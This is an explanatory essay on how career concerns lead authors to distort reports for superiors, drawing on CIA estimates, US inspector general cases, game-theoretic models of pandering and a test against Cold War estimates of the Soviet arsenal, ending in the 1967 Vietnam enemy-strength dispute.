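# How career incentives distort reports written for superiors, from intelligence estimates to AI incident reports

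## Why authors avoid surprising their superiors

Governments, companies and regulators act on reports from people whose careers they often control. An intelligence officer writes for a president who can replace the head of the agency, and an auditor may write about a department whose leaders help decide whether the auditor keeps the job. This dependence can shift a report towards what its reader expects, even when everyone who worked on it is honest.

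An episode at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) shows how review can weaken a finding before it reaches superiors. Some months before the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, a CIA analyst circulated a draft on German reunification. The agency's experts thought the obstacles were still too large for reunification to be under serious consideration. He argued that this was no longer true. His colleagues each asked for small changes to prevent overstatement or misreading. A senior reviewer then cut nearly all of the new argument from the key judgements, the section busy readers rely on, and left the rest deep in the text. On 9 November, CIA experts were explaining to President George H. W. Bush why the Wall would probably stand for some time when a staff member came in and urged him to turn on the television because the Wall was opening.

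Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, tells the story in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. He gives no indication that anyone wrote a false sentence.

The president in this story is the principal, the person or body that a report is written for and that acts on it. A commander, a board, a regulator or the public can also be the principal. The author is anyone who writes or edits the report, including the colleagues and the senior reviewer. A career concern is an author's interest in promotion, reappointment or good standing, which depend on how the principal judges the report. Davis blames the draft's failure on the colleagues' attachment to the accepted picture of Germany. He calls them well-informed and well-intentioned, and does not claim that career concerns caused the failure.

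*Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (Johnston, 2005), which draws on 489 interviews and long observation of analysts at work, reports a taboo on reversing a judgement that an agency had already given to policymakers. Analysts expected to lose trust and influence among their colleagues if they changed their minds, and agencies feared for their funding and access. One analyst, who as a newcomer had written a piece that disagreed with the agency's line, told Johnston, "I'm more careful about that now." Such remarks show only what analysts believed about their prospects, but that belief can shape a report whether or not it is correct.

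### Surprising reports and surprising events

Superiors who say they want "no surprises" may mean surprising reports, which contradict what they already believe, or surprising events, which contradict what earlier reports led them to expect. Authors learn opposite habits depending on which meaning they act on.

An official might learn that a benefits office has miscalculated thousands of payments while the minister believes the scheme runs well. If the minister punishes people who bring bad news, the official has a reason to describe the error as under review, and to wait. If the minister takes bad news calmly but dismisses officials when a newspaper later reveals a problem nobody had mentioned, the official has a reason to report the error at once.

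Most superiors punish authors to some degree both for surprising reports and for surprising events. For the official in March, punishment for a surprising report would be immediate and almost certain, while punishment for a surprising event would come only after verification, when someone discovers the true state of affairs by a route the author does not control. By then the author may have moved on.

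Both pressures can operate in one organisation. Johnston noticed that novice analysts tended to worry about getting a fact wrong, while senior analysts, managers and the readers of intelligence tended to worry about being surprised. Those readers wanted warning of surprising events, but such a warning would often have to be surprising itself, and the taboo on changing the agency's line penalised surprising reports.

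New Zealand has an official "no surprises" rule, which as written concerns events. Crown Law's *Chief Executives and the ‘No Surprises’ Principle* (2016), guidance from the government's legal office, requires the head of a department to tell the minister promptly about significant or controversial matters, especially those that may become public. These include serious mistakes, such as a material error in calculating an entitlement. The Public Service Commission's *Free and frank advice* lists the rule among the duties of candid advisers. Larkindale (2020), in *No Surprises*, traces it to a practice once called "early warning" and insists that officials have no duty to spare a minister political embarrassment. He also describes political advisers in ministers' offices who sometimes block information on its way up. Where an adviser treats an unwelcome briefing as the kind of surprise the rule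 forbids, officials will learn from the rule to keep quiet.

A recent American case comes closer to that second reading. Congress placed inspectors general inside federal departments to audit them independently. NOTUS reported in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* that Cheryl Mason, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, ended her office's early public alerts about alarming problems after the secretary's office complained that they distracted senior staff. Mason confirmed the change and said the alerts were burdensome and had little effect. An employee said Mason had also asked whether staff could take concerns to the department's leaders without writing about them in public reports. Such an arrangement would still give early news to the secretary, but not to Congress and the public, whom an inspector general also serves.

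### The forms that distortion takes

A report can mislead without a lie in several ways, and more than one often occurs in the same text.

- Omission: the author leaves a finding out. Auditors at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) wrote in a draft that $32 million of a $44 million programme against waste and fraud in aid to Pakistan had gone on fringe benefits, consultants and travel. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *New Report of IG Concealment*, the public audit lacked the finding, which the office put in a confidential letter to managers.
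- Softened wording: the finding stays but loses force. An employee of the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, told NOTUS of "extra time on the tone" of certain reports, out of nervousness about the administration's reaction.
- Hedging: the author words a judgement so vaguely that no outcome can prove it wrong. A forecast that a regime "could face growing instability", with no date and no probability, survives both a revolution and ten quiet years.
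- Narrow scope, where scope means the period, systems and questions that an investigation is allowed to cover: Mason struck whole sections on the loss of primary care physicians from one report, as drafts that NOTUS obtained show, and told staff that the subject lay outside its scope.
- Delay: as a senior officer for Latin America, Davis held back a junior analyst's paper because it contradicted his own view of a country. Events soon proved him wrong, and the paper came out just in time to earn the CIA some praise.
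- Favourable choice of baseline: the author compares the present with whatever makes it look best. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose on the previous year. The managers went further than choosing a baseline. They shifted shipments and prepaid for services so that each year compared well with the last, at a cost to the firm.
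- Small revisions that hide a large change: the author moves a judgement slightly in each edition, so that no reader ever meets a reversal. US intelligence standards of 2007, which Tetlock and Mellers reproduce, require analysts to highlight a changed judgement and explain it.

These descriptions cover what happens to a text, but the same edit can have different causes. In the Heinz case, the motive was the bonus. Davis delayed the paper because he disagreed with it, and Mason gives scope as her reason for the cuts.

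Career incentives do not always favour caution. Davis recalls that for decades the CIA in practice prized volume, speed and a confident single forecast. He twice won recognition for predicting military coups in good time. His subsequent predictions of when the officers would hand power back to civilians were wrong by twelve years in one case and more than twenty in the other.

### Distortion towards alarm

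Most of the examples so far involve reports that understate bad news. Where missing a threat harms an author more than giving a false warning, reports overstate threats instead.

Tetlock and Mellers imagine three equally skilled forecasters who must judge which countries are acquiring nuclear weapons. Some innocent countries behave suspiciously and some guilty ones do not, so every forecaster will make mistakes. The forecasters differ only in how much evidence they need before giving a warning. One accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss, another does the opposite, and the third weighs both errors equally.

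The penalties for false alarms and misses set that threshold. Suppose an author loses one unit of standing for a false alarm and nine for a miss. If the threat is real with probability *p*, the author's expected loss is 1 − *p* for warning and 9*p* for staying silent, so the author does best to warn whenever *p* is above one in ten. If the two penalties are swapped, the author does best to stay silent until *p* passes nine in ten. Two authors with the same evidence and ability, one under each set of penalties, would then send opposite reports about any threat with a probability between those two values. As Tetlock and Mellers point out, new penalties that leave forecasters' ability unchanged can only alter the mix of errors.

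Davis observes that the public seldom pays much attention when an analyst fails to foresee good news, such as German reunification, but remembers a missed attack. An organisation that punishes analysts only when a bad event surprises it should therefore expect false alarms along with early warnings. Some superiors want that trade-off. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that even a one percent chance of a nuclear weapon reaching terrorists was too high. An analyst who applies such a threshold on request, and states it, distorts nothing, but the warning becomes misleading if the superior takes it for a neutral estimate.

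### Telling career concerns from error, shared belief and orders

An inaccurate report is weak evidence about its author's motives, because honest error can also produce one. In August 1978, the CIA's senior political analyst on Iran judged that the country was not even in a "pre-revolutionary" situation. Five months later, revolutionary unrest drove out the shah. The analyst had followed Iran for more than twenty years and spoke Farsi. Davis uses the case to show that well-qualified people get things badly wrong, and he reports no pressure on the analyst.

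Shared assumptions are harder to tell apart from career concerns, because they too produce reports that surprise nobody. In October 1973 CIA analysts could see Egypt and Syria mobilising, but took the movements for exercises or defensive measures because they assumed that Egypt would not attack before it had rebuilt its air force. Israeli intelligence assumed the same. The analysts' assessment that war was unlikely reached Secretary of State Henry Kissinger hours after he had learned from other sources that it had begun. Their supervisor later told Davis that they had kept waiting for one more sign before sounding the alarm, until the war was under way. The delay looks timid, but the analysts seem to have believed what they wrote, whereas pandering means reporting what a superior already believes despite having evidence against it.

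In 1962, the analysts estimating Soviet intentions in Cuba knew that President Kennedy would welcome a reassuring answer. Analysts in that position usually deny that such knowledge affects them, but Davis thinks it often does, without their noticing.

When a superior orders an author to deceive, the decision to mislead is the superior's. The author may obey for the sake of a career, but changing the author's outlook would not remove the cause. Davis mentions analysts whose bosses told them to "fix" a text to suit an office's interests, which falls somewhere between an order to deceive and ordinary bureaucratic bargaining.

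Three kinds of evidence help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Draft compared with final text | Reports compared with later truth | Reports after incentives change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career concern | Unwelcome findings shrink and welcome ones stay | Errors lean the way that suits the author's standing | Reports change though the facts do not |
| Honest error | Edits run in both directions | Errors scatter | No change |
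| Shared assumptions | The draft already holds the expected view, unless a dissenter wrote it | Errors lean towards the common belief | No change until the belief gives way |
| Order to deceive | A change that investigators can trace to one instruction | Errors lean the way the superior wanted | Change when the superior leaves or withdraws the order |

Comparing drafts of the USAID audits shows that criticism was removed, but not why. The Washington Post obtained 12 drafts from 2011 to 2013 and found that more than 400 negative references were missing from the final versions. It also interviewed eight current auditors and employees who, according to Government Executive's *USAID Watchdog Softened Audits, Whistleblowers Tell Post* (2014), feared retribution if they gave their names. Some auditors said that the acting head, Michael Carroll, wanted no controversy while he awaited Senate confirmation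 to the permanent post. That would be a career motive, but it is the auditors' interpretation. Carroll said of the Pakistan finding that the auditors lacked the evidence to show that the programme had failed, and that a letter spared them a long rewrite. Good editors also remove unsupported criticism, so it would help to know whether unsupported praise was removed at the same rate. Carroll was nominated only in 2013, so his nomination cannot by itself explain the earliest cuts, though he may have hoped for the post before then.

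A Senate subcommittee found evidence about motive when it investigated Charles Edwards, the acting inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. It concluded that he had compromised his independence while he sought the permanent job. The Project On Government Oversight's *Senate Subcommittee Slams Former Acting Homeland Security IG* recounts that employees told the investigators his interest in the nomination "went beyond proper ambition."

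Checking reports against what later proved true is useful only across many reports, because a single wrong report is consistent with every row of the table. Even then, the comparison can mislead. Tetlock and Mellers note that a sound warning can look false because the superior acted on it and prevented the harm, as may have happened with experts' warnings about Y2K computer faults.

The best evidence that incentives affect reports comes from cases where the incentives change and little else does. In 2025 President Trump dismissed USAID's inspector general, Paul Martin, one day after Martin issued a critical report on the dismantling of the agency. Straight Arrow News' *Watchdog group may not release reports on USAID cuts* summarises Washington Post reporting that his former office then held back two more critical reports for fear of retaliation. The Daily Herald added that Congress had asked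 for one of them, on aid to Gaza, but had not received it. This sequence fits a concern about careers, but the Gaza draft was only two weeks old, and ordinary review can take that long.

Trump dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general in his second term. According to a count cited by NOTUS, inspectors general at cabinet departments issued on average 15 percent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. Staff told NOTUS that they feared the consequences of writing anything unwelcome. But their offices had also lost nearly a fifth of their staff, so they would probably have published less even if nobody had been afraid.

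## A model of pandering and its test on estimates of the Soviet arsenal

A better test than the drop in inspectors general's reports would take one kind of report, written for a series of superiors with different beliefs, and compare each report with the truth. US estimates of Soviet nuclear weapons come close to allowing this. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan received figures for Soviet missiles and bombers, and researchers produced far more reliable figures after the Cold War.

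In *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, Oliver Latham models how career concerns could shift estimates of the Soviet arsenal towards a president's beliefs, then looks for that pattern in the estimates. He wrote it at the University of Cambridge as a job-market paper, which young economists circulate when applying for academic posts, usually before peer review.

### The president and the director

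The principal in the model is a president, and the author is the director of an intelligence agency. Each round has six steps.

1. The Soviet threat is either high or low. The president starts with a belief about which it is, and the director knows that belief.
2. The director receives a signal, "high" or "low". Some directors are perfectly informed and always receive the right signal. The others are fallible, and their signal is right more often than not. The president cannot tell which kind of director he has.
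3. The director reports "high" or "low". A perfectly informed director reports truthfully, but a fallible one may report the opposite of his signal.
4. The president acts on the report.
5. Verification may follow, for example through a defector or an allied intelligence service.
6. The president revises his opinion of the director and decides whether to keep him.

The president benefits when he or his successor chooses the right action, so he doesn't want flattery and has a reason to leave his successor a well-informed director. A better reputation raises a director's chance of staying, though illness or scandal can end his tenure whatever he reports.

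In the basic version of Latham's model, the director wants only to keep his job. He differs from the advisers in an older line of theory, surveyed in Valsecchi's *Learning from Experts* (2018), who distort information because they want a different decision from the principal. In an extension, the director also cares whether the president acts correctly, which makes him more honest with most presidents. It makes no difference when the president's belief is so strong that he would ignore a contrary report, since agreeing with him then does not harm the decision.

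### Why agreement raises the director's standing

Suppose the president thinks there is an 80% chance that the threat is high and believes that all directors report honestly. Half of all directors are perfectly informed, and the other half receive signals that are 75% accurate.

The president puts the chance of a high threat at 80%, so he would then expect a perfectly informed director to report "high" 80% of the time. He would expect a fallible director to do so only 65% of the time, by being right about a high threat (0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60) or wrong about a low one (0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05). Because the two kinds of director are equally common, the president can apply Bayes' rule by comparing those percentages.

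| | "High" report | "Low" report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a perfectly informed director makes it | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that a fallible director makes it | 65% | 35% |
| Chance that the director is perfectly informed, given the report | 80 / (80 + 65) = 55.2% | 20 / (20 + 35) = 36.4% |

The last row shows the director's standing when the truth stays hidden. From a starting point of 50%, a "high" report, which the president expects, raises it by about 5 points, and a "low" report lowers it by almost 14. The president is reasoning correctly, because given his beliefs, a "low" report is more likely to come from a director who gets things wrong. A fallible director with a "low" signal can therefore gain 18.8 points by reporting "high" instead.

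### What verification changes

If the truth comes out and the report was wrong, the president knows the director is fallible, and the director's standing drops to zero. If the report was right, his standing is 100 / (100 + 75) = 57.1%, whichever report he made.

Latham assumes that directors start with no view about the threat, so a "low" signal leaves a fallible director 75% sure that the threat is low. If verification were certain, an honest report would give him an expected standing of 0.75 × 57.1 = 42.9%. A false "high" report would give him 0.25 × 57.1 = 14.3%, so he would lose 28.6 points by pandering.

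To combine the two cases, assume that the chance of reappointment rises linearly with standing, so that a point of standing is always worth the same. If *m* is the probability of verification, a director whom the president believes to be truthful gains by suppressing a contrary signal when

18.8 × (1 − *m*) > 28.6 × *m*,

which holds when *m* is below 18.8 / 47.4, or about 40%. Above that level he does better to report what he found. Studies of pollution reports in India and China offer field evidence on whether verification has this effect.

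The 40% threshold holds only if the director starts without a view of his own. If he shared the president's 80% belief in a high threat, he would still think a high threat 57% likely (0.20 / 0.35) after a "low" signal, and reporting "high" would be his best choice even if verification were certain. Verification therefore discourages an author from reporting what the principal believes only if the author doubts it himself.

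### How often a fallible director panders

A president who understands these incentives will not assume that every report is honest. The more often fallible directors suppress "low" signals, the more "high" reports come from them, and the less a "high" report improves a director's standing. In equilibrium, the president is right about how often fallible directors suppress "low" signals, and a fallible director with a "low" signal gains nothing by changing his behaviour.

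With no chance of verification, that point comes when fallible directors report "low" as often as perfectly informed ones do, which is 20% of the time. Fallible directors receive "low" signals 35% of the time, so they must pass on 20/35, or 4/7, of those signals and suppress the other 3/7, about 43%. Either report then leaves a director's standing at 50%, so pandering brings no advantage. If fallible directors all became honest and the president came to trust them, pandering would become advantageous again.

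By the same arithmetic, a fallible director suppresses a larger share of contrary signals when the president is surer of a high threat. With no verification, the share is 11% when the president is 60% sure, 43% when he is 80% sure and 67% when he is 90% sure. A one-in-five chance of verification lowers the 43% to about a quarter.

The model also has an equilibrium in which presidents ignore every report, and directors therefore have no reason to make them informative. Latham shows that this cannot happen if enough new directors are perfectly informed. If the others' signals are 75% accurate, it is enough for one third of new directors to be perfectly informed.

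### How a reader should adjust

A reader can measure a report's strength by its likelihood ratio, the probability of receiving the report if it is true divided by the probability of receiving it if it is false. The table gives these probabilities for the example with no verification.

| Report | Probability if the threat is high | Probability if the threat is low | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
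| "High", all directors honest | 0.875 | 0.125 | 7 |
| "Low", all directors honest | 0.125 | 0.875 | 7 |
| "High", fallible directors pander | 0.929 | 0.286 | 3.25 |
| "Low", fallible directors pander | 0.071 | 0.714 | 10 |

The first two rows average a perfectly informed director, who is always right, with a fallible one, who is right 75% of the time. The third row divides the probability of a "high" report when the threat is high by its probability when the threat is low. When the threat is low, a perfectly informed director never reports "high". A fallible one does so if his signal is wrong (0.25) or if he suppresses a correct one (0.75 × 3/7 = 0.321), a total probability of 0.571, so the average for the two directors is 0.286. When the threat is high, the perfectly informed director always reports it and the fallible one does so with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 3/7 = 0.857, for an average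 of 0.929. The ratio is therefore 0.929 / 0.286 = 3.25.

A fallible director's "low" report reaches the president only if the director decides not to suppress it. When the threat is low, the president receives a "low" report with probability (1 + 0.75 × 4/7) / 2 = 0.714. When the threat is high, only a fallible director can report "low", and the probability is (0.25 × 4/7) / 2 = 0.071. A "low" report is therefore 10 times as likely when the threat is low as when it is high.

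The president's 80% belief in a high threat is equivalent to odds of 4 to 1. A "high" report should raise those odds to 13 to 1, or 93%, but a president who assumes all directors are honest would raise them to 28 to 1, or 97%. A "low" report should reduce his belief in a high threat to 29%, but the trusting president would reduce it only to 36%. He therefore gives too much weight to reports that agree with him and too little to those that contradict him. He also receives fewer contradictory reports than he would if all directors were honest. When the threat is low, the probability of a "low" report falls from 88% to 71%.

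Readers of actual reports don't know the share of fallible authors or how often they pander, so they should not apply the values 3.25 and 10 to those reports. Both corrections keep the same direction at any rate of suppression, as long as some authors are perfectly informed and truthful.

### Other ways reputation distorts advice

The president in Latham's model can judge a report only against a prior belief. In Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), a manager has gathered some information of his own and judges a worker's findings by how well they agree with it. A worker who has some idea of what the manager has learned will shade his findings towards it. Tying pay to the manager's assessment makes the worker investigate harder, but it also gives him more reason to echo the manager. A firm that needs honest reports may therefore do better to tie pay less closely to the manager's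 assessment and accept less effort.

In the worked example, the director stopped pandering once verification was likely enough, partly because the only possible reports were "high" and "low". *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006), by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, models experts whose evidence comes in finer grades. Their reports remain distorted even though readers always learn the truth. Suppose everyone expects 100 missiles and an analyst's evidence points to 200. Weighing the two equally, he thinks the truth is about 150. If readers take his report at face value and judge him by how close it comes to the truth, he does best to claim that his evidence pointed to 150. Readers who foresee this can't trust the exact figure. Lukyanov and Vlasova summarise the result in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) by saying that communication becomes coarse. The analyst can credibly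 convey that the number is higher than expected, but not by how much.

Authors may also slant their reports away from what the principal believes. In Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an adviser wants what the principal wants, but the principal suspects that some advisers are biased. Suppose a president thinks that some officers exaggerate Soviet strength to win bigger budgets. An honest officer with evidence of a high threat may report a low one to avoid looking like one of them, even if the president himself leans towards "high". To correct such a report, a reader would have to know which bias the author was afraid of seeming to have.

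Some experts can avoid verification. Lukyanov and Vlasova consider an expert who recommends either a safe course or a risky one, where only the risky course produces an outcome that others can judge. If a visible failure would lower the expert's standing by three units and a success would raise it by one, he recommends the risky course only when its chance of success is at least 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. A bonus worth two units for success would lower the threshold to 50%. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that if the damage from failure grows enough with reputation, compared with the reward for success, senior experts will demand stronger evidence than junior ones before they recommend the risky course.

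Clearer feedback may even lead to less advice when an author can stay silent. In *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), a client's project cannot start until an expert approves it. If the work becomes easier for the client, the client puts in more effort, and a failure is harder to blame on poor execution. The expert may then withhold approval indefinitely to protect his reputation. The paper proves that this can happen but does not claim that it usually does. Latham's model excludes this possibility because the director has to report in every round.

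*Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) describes behavior closer to hedging. An expert can tell a client to act, or to act only under a stated condition. Adding the condition helps only if the expert is competent, and nobody, including the expert, knows whether he is. In one example, simple advice is right half the time, and conditional advice from a competent expert is right 90% of the time. If the expert has a 25% chance of being competent, his conditional advice is right 60% of the time overall. Success would raise his reputation to 37.5%, and failure would cut it to about 6%. Simple advice leaves it at 25%, because the outcome doesn't depend on his competence. If he keeps his job only while his reputation is at least 25%, conditional advice is more likely to be right but carries a 40% risk of dismissal. Davies notes that the client can remove the expert's reason to avoid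 conditional advice by guaranteeing his job whatever the outcome.

In other settings, career concerns encourage candour. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models a panel whose members are privately worse off if they report against their own leanings, such as a leaning toward a sponsor's interest, but gain standing if they later prove right. If readers know each member's leaning, they partly excuse a report that follows it. Publishing only how many members lean each way removes that excuse while still helping readers interpret the panel as a whole. On a large panel where almost nobody yet reports against a leaning, the reputational reward for doing so is four times as large when leanings are secret as when they are public, and five times as large when only the count is published. Members sign their reports under all three rules, so the result doesn't support anonymous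 authorship.

### Comparing the estimates with the real arsenal

Latham tests his model on Top Secret annual estimates of Soviet strategic weapons, and mentions the dispute over enemy numbers in Vietnam only as an anecdote. The estimates covered intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, which could strike the continental United States. Each report gave figures for the current year and forecasts for later ones.

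He takes the true numbers from series for 1956 to 1989 that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Natural Resources Defense Council compiled in 2003. He measures error as the estimate minus the true number, so a positive error means the agencies overstated Soviet strength. Where a report offered several scenarios, he generally takes the one its authors thought most likely, and he matches forecasts to the arms agreements that the two sides actually followed. Censors had blacked out some figures, especially in later reports. The main analysis uses 317 measured errors.

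The estimates erred in both directions. Under Eisenhower, they showed a fast-growing force of intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union had none. Under Johnson, they were well below the true number of launchers, and from the early Nixon years on, they were mostly too high.

Latham measures each president's hawkishness in two ways. The first is a standard left-right score from political science, based on the positions presidents took on votes in Congress. It is only a rough guide to their views on the Soviet Union, and a president may have taken those positions after reading the estimates under study. The second score is based on defence speeches each president gave before receiving sensitive intelligence. Latham compares the vocabulary of these speeches with that of the most liberal and most conservative tenths of Congress in defence debates at the time. Reagan is the most hawkish president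 on both scores. Kennedy ranks well above Johnson and Carter on the speech score, but is to the left of Johnson on the left-right score. For Nixon, Latham had to use speeches from the 1960 campaign, eight years before Nixon won the presidency.

The model implies that errors should become more positive as presidents become more hawkish. Latham finds this pattern with both scores. His figures show how much the error for one type of weapon rises with each one-point increase in the score.

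| Version of the test | Left-right score | Speech score |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 122.8 (43.9), 5% | 128.4 (41.5), 5% |
| Only reports from before Carter's presidency | 151.2 (58.9), 10% | 156.4 (46.0), 5% |
| Allowing for differences between CIA directors | 129.4 (29.7), 1% | 119.5 (28.8), 1% |
| Allowing for superpower tension | 83.0 (32.2), 5% | 89.5 (27.8), 5% |
| Allowing for a curved trend over time | 98.7 (49.7), 10% | 103.7 (48.0), 10% |
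| One average error per president | 60.8 (38.5), not significant | 70.6 (43.9), not significant |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors, and the percentage is the significance level. Latham calculates that a president one standard deviation more hawkish received estimates about 60 weapons higher for each type.

Under the model, hawkishness should also matter more where verification is less likely, though this requires an extra assumption about how strongly directors respond. Latham treats forecasts as harder to verify than figures for the current year. The effect of hawkishness is 42 for current figures and 164 for forecasts on the left-right score, and 68 and 165 on the speech score. These gaps are significant only at the 10% level. They would also appear if analysts shared the fears of their time, because any assumption can influence a forecast more than a current figure.

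In the first year of a president's first term, the link is small and not significant, but it is larger in each of the next three years. Analysts may need time to learn what a new president believes. Latham notes that they may also avoid abrupt changes that would look like pandering, and that the first year's reports may still draw on work done under the previous president.

### How far the test supports pandering

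The main weakness is that the data cover only seven presidents. Each president has a single hawkishness score, so the 317 errors are not independent pieces of evidence about presidents. Latham allows for this by grouping the errors by president when he calculates the uncertainty. When he reduces the data to one average per president, the estimated effect falls by about half and is no longer statistically significant, as he expected with so few observations.

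Eisenhower has a large influence on the results. The average error was greatest under him, when the Soviet arsenal was small. If Latham measures errors as a percentage of the true number, the left-right score still has a significant effect, but the speech score does not. Once he also allows for superpower tension, neither is significant, and the effect of the speech score turns negative. He argues that percentages give the Eisenhower years far too much weight. Without those years, the speech score becomes significant and the left-right score falls just short of significance. Latham has reasons to leave Eisenhower out, such as weak US surveillance at the time, but the result is fragile because it changes this much with one president.

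Staff changes are a less likely explanation. If hawkish presidents had appointed hawkish analysts, reports could have changed without anyone pandering. But new presidents did not routinely replace the CIA director before Carter did so in 1977, and the link is at least as strong in the earlier reports. It also holds when Latham controls for differences between directors, which in effect compares the same director under different presidents, though only four directors in his sample served more than one president.

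Tension between the superpowers is a more serious rival explanation. Voters may choose hawkish presidents in tense times, and hawkish presidents may increase the tension. In either case, analysts might overestimate Soviet forces out of fear rather than concern for their careers. Latham measures tension with the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the *Bulletin* thinks the world is to nuclear war. Controlling for the clock reduces the effect of hawkishness by about a third. In the tests that use the speech score for hawkishness, the clock still has a significant effect, and Latham accepts that tension may have influenced the estimates. The clock reflects only one group's judgement, so it may miss some of the fear that analysts felt.

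Analysts' working habits also affected the estimates. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the agency's work, estimates relied on worst-case judgements as well as the most likely ones. Always assuming the worst would raise the figures under every president, so it could not explain why they rose with a president's hawkishness, and it fits badly with the low figures under Johnson. But if analysts assumed the worst mainly in dangerous years, the habit could produce much of Latham's pattern.

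Latham doubts that presidents ordered the errors. Only the president, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council saw these reports, so they were of little use for persuading Congress or the public. But the Wilson Center describes a debate over the estimating process from 1960 to 1973, in which many policymakers demanded estimates closer to their policy needs. The debate ended when the office that prepared the estimates was abolished. Analysts who give in to open demands may be protecting their careers, but they are not responding to the unspoken incentive in Latham's model, where the president wants the truth.

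Latham's evidence shows that errors tended to follow presidents' views, a pattern pandering would produce. But it includes no drafts and no measure of what happened to directors who disagreed, so it cannot establish that career concerns caused the errors.

### Accurate but cautious forecasts in Canada

In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what later happened. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. When their probabilities were off, they were mainly underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than their stated probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

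Concern for reputation could produce this underconfidence. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of an event but writes 75%. On a common measure of accuracy, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, his expected penalty rises only from 0.09 to about 0.11. If the event fails to happen, though, his penalty is 0.56 instead of 0.81, and he looks much less foolish. An analyst who fears a conspicuous mistake more than a slightly worse average would therefore write 75%. Mandel and Barnes found more underconfidence in forecasts that mattered more for policy, which fits this explanation. Their finding also fits the explanation that analysts are more careful when a confident error could do more damage.

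This kind of underconfidence differs from hedging, because the forecasts had probabilities that Mandel and Barnes could score. Few fell between 40% and 60%, where an analyst avoiding commitment would be expected to stay. But researchers can score only forecasts clear enough to check against an outcome, so a study of this design provides little evidence about the vaguest statements in the same reports.

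Good overall accuracy does not rule out pandering either. In Latham's model, pandering makes reports that agree with the principal weaker evidence and reports that disagree stronger evidence, and a single accuracy score for all reports combines the two effects. A direct test would record what ministers believed before each report, then score the forecasts that matched those beliefs separately from the ones that didn't.

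## The count of enemy forces in Vietnam, 1967

Latham's data on Soviet weapons don't include the drafts or private messages that could show why a number changed. Both exist for the count of enemy forces that the United States faced in South Vietnam. Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* reconstructs the dispute over that count from the CIA's files. Ford was a CIA officer and a friend of people on both sides, and some of his most telling quotations come from interviews they gave him more than twenty years later.

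By 1967 the United States was fighting a war of attrition. Its commanders expected to win by killing and capturing enemy troops faster than the enemy could replace them, so the estimate of enemy strength became the measure of progress. Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), General William Westmoreland's headquarters in Saigon, predicted in mid-1967 that enemy losses would soon exceed replacements. The effect would depend on the size of the enemy force. A net loss of 50,000 people in a year would shrink a force of 300,000 by a sixth, but a force of 500,000 by only a tenth.

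### Whom to count

An order of battle lists an enemy's units and their strength. According to Latham, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, was responsible for this count. According to Ford, it was MACV's job, and CIA officers long accepted that. The DIA's role was to defend MACV's figures in Washington.

The two sides hardly disagreed about regular troops. In a May 1967 study, CIA analysts accepted the official figure of 115,000 as probably about right. The dispute was over everyone else who worked for the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. Special National Intelligence Estimate 14.3-67, the intelligence agencies' joint report of 13 November 1967, describes these groups. A library database lists it under a misleading title, as CIA's *Bomb Damage Inflicted on North Vietnam through Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967).

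| Group | What its members did | Estimated number | In the military total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forces | Fought full time in North Vietnamese or Viet Cong units | 118,000 | Yes |
| Administrative services | Supplied and supported the troops | 35,000–40,000 | Yes |
| Guerrillas | Raided, sabotaged and protected villages in small units | 70,000–90,000 | Yes |
| Political organisation | Governed Viet Cong areas and recruited | 75,000–85,000 at its core | No |
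| Self-defence forces | Guarded their own villages part time | No current figure | No |
| Secret self-defence forces | Gathered intelligence in contested and government areas | No current figure | No |
| Assault Youth | Moved supplies full time, often near battlefields | No current figure | No |

The self-defence forces included people of all ages, many of them women, and most had no weapons. They built bunkers, warned of approaching troops and sometimes inflicted casualties on them. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the self-defence forces belonged in a count of soldiers.

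### Captured documents and an old guess

For years MACV put the number of irregulars (guerrillas and militia) at 100,000 to 120,000. George Allen, who had studied the war as an Army, DIA and CIA analyst, traced the figure to a rough guess his own team had made in Saigon in early 1962. Sam Adams, a younger CIA analyst, complained in a memorandum of 9 November 1967, *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text*, that US intelligence had done no research on the irregulars between that guess and September 1966.

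By that time American troops were capturing large numbers of Viet Cong documents, and Adams worked through them. In September 1966 he proposed at least doubling the count of irregulars. A longer study, with 83 footnotes, put the number at 250,000 to 300,000. The CIA never published it, and its stated reason was that MACV was about to publish its own study. Latham, quoting the historian Christopher Andrew, adds that Adams found one memo in a folder marked "indefinite hold", and that an official told him the order of battle was not the CIA's concern.

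By December 1966 Adams believed the enemy's total strength was 600,000. Few colleagues estimated that many, but many agreed that MACV's count was far too low. George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, advised in January 1967 that the total should be raised and might need to be doubled. In May the CIA told the State Department that the enemy's strength was probably around 500,000, while MACV's figure was 292,000.

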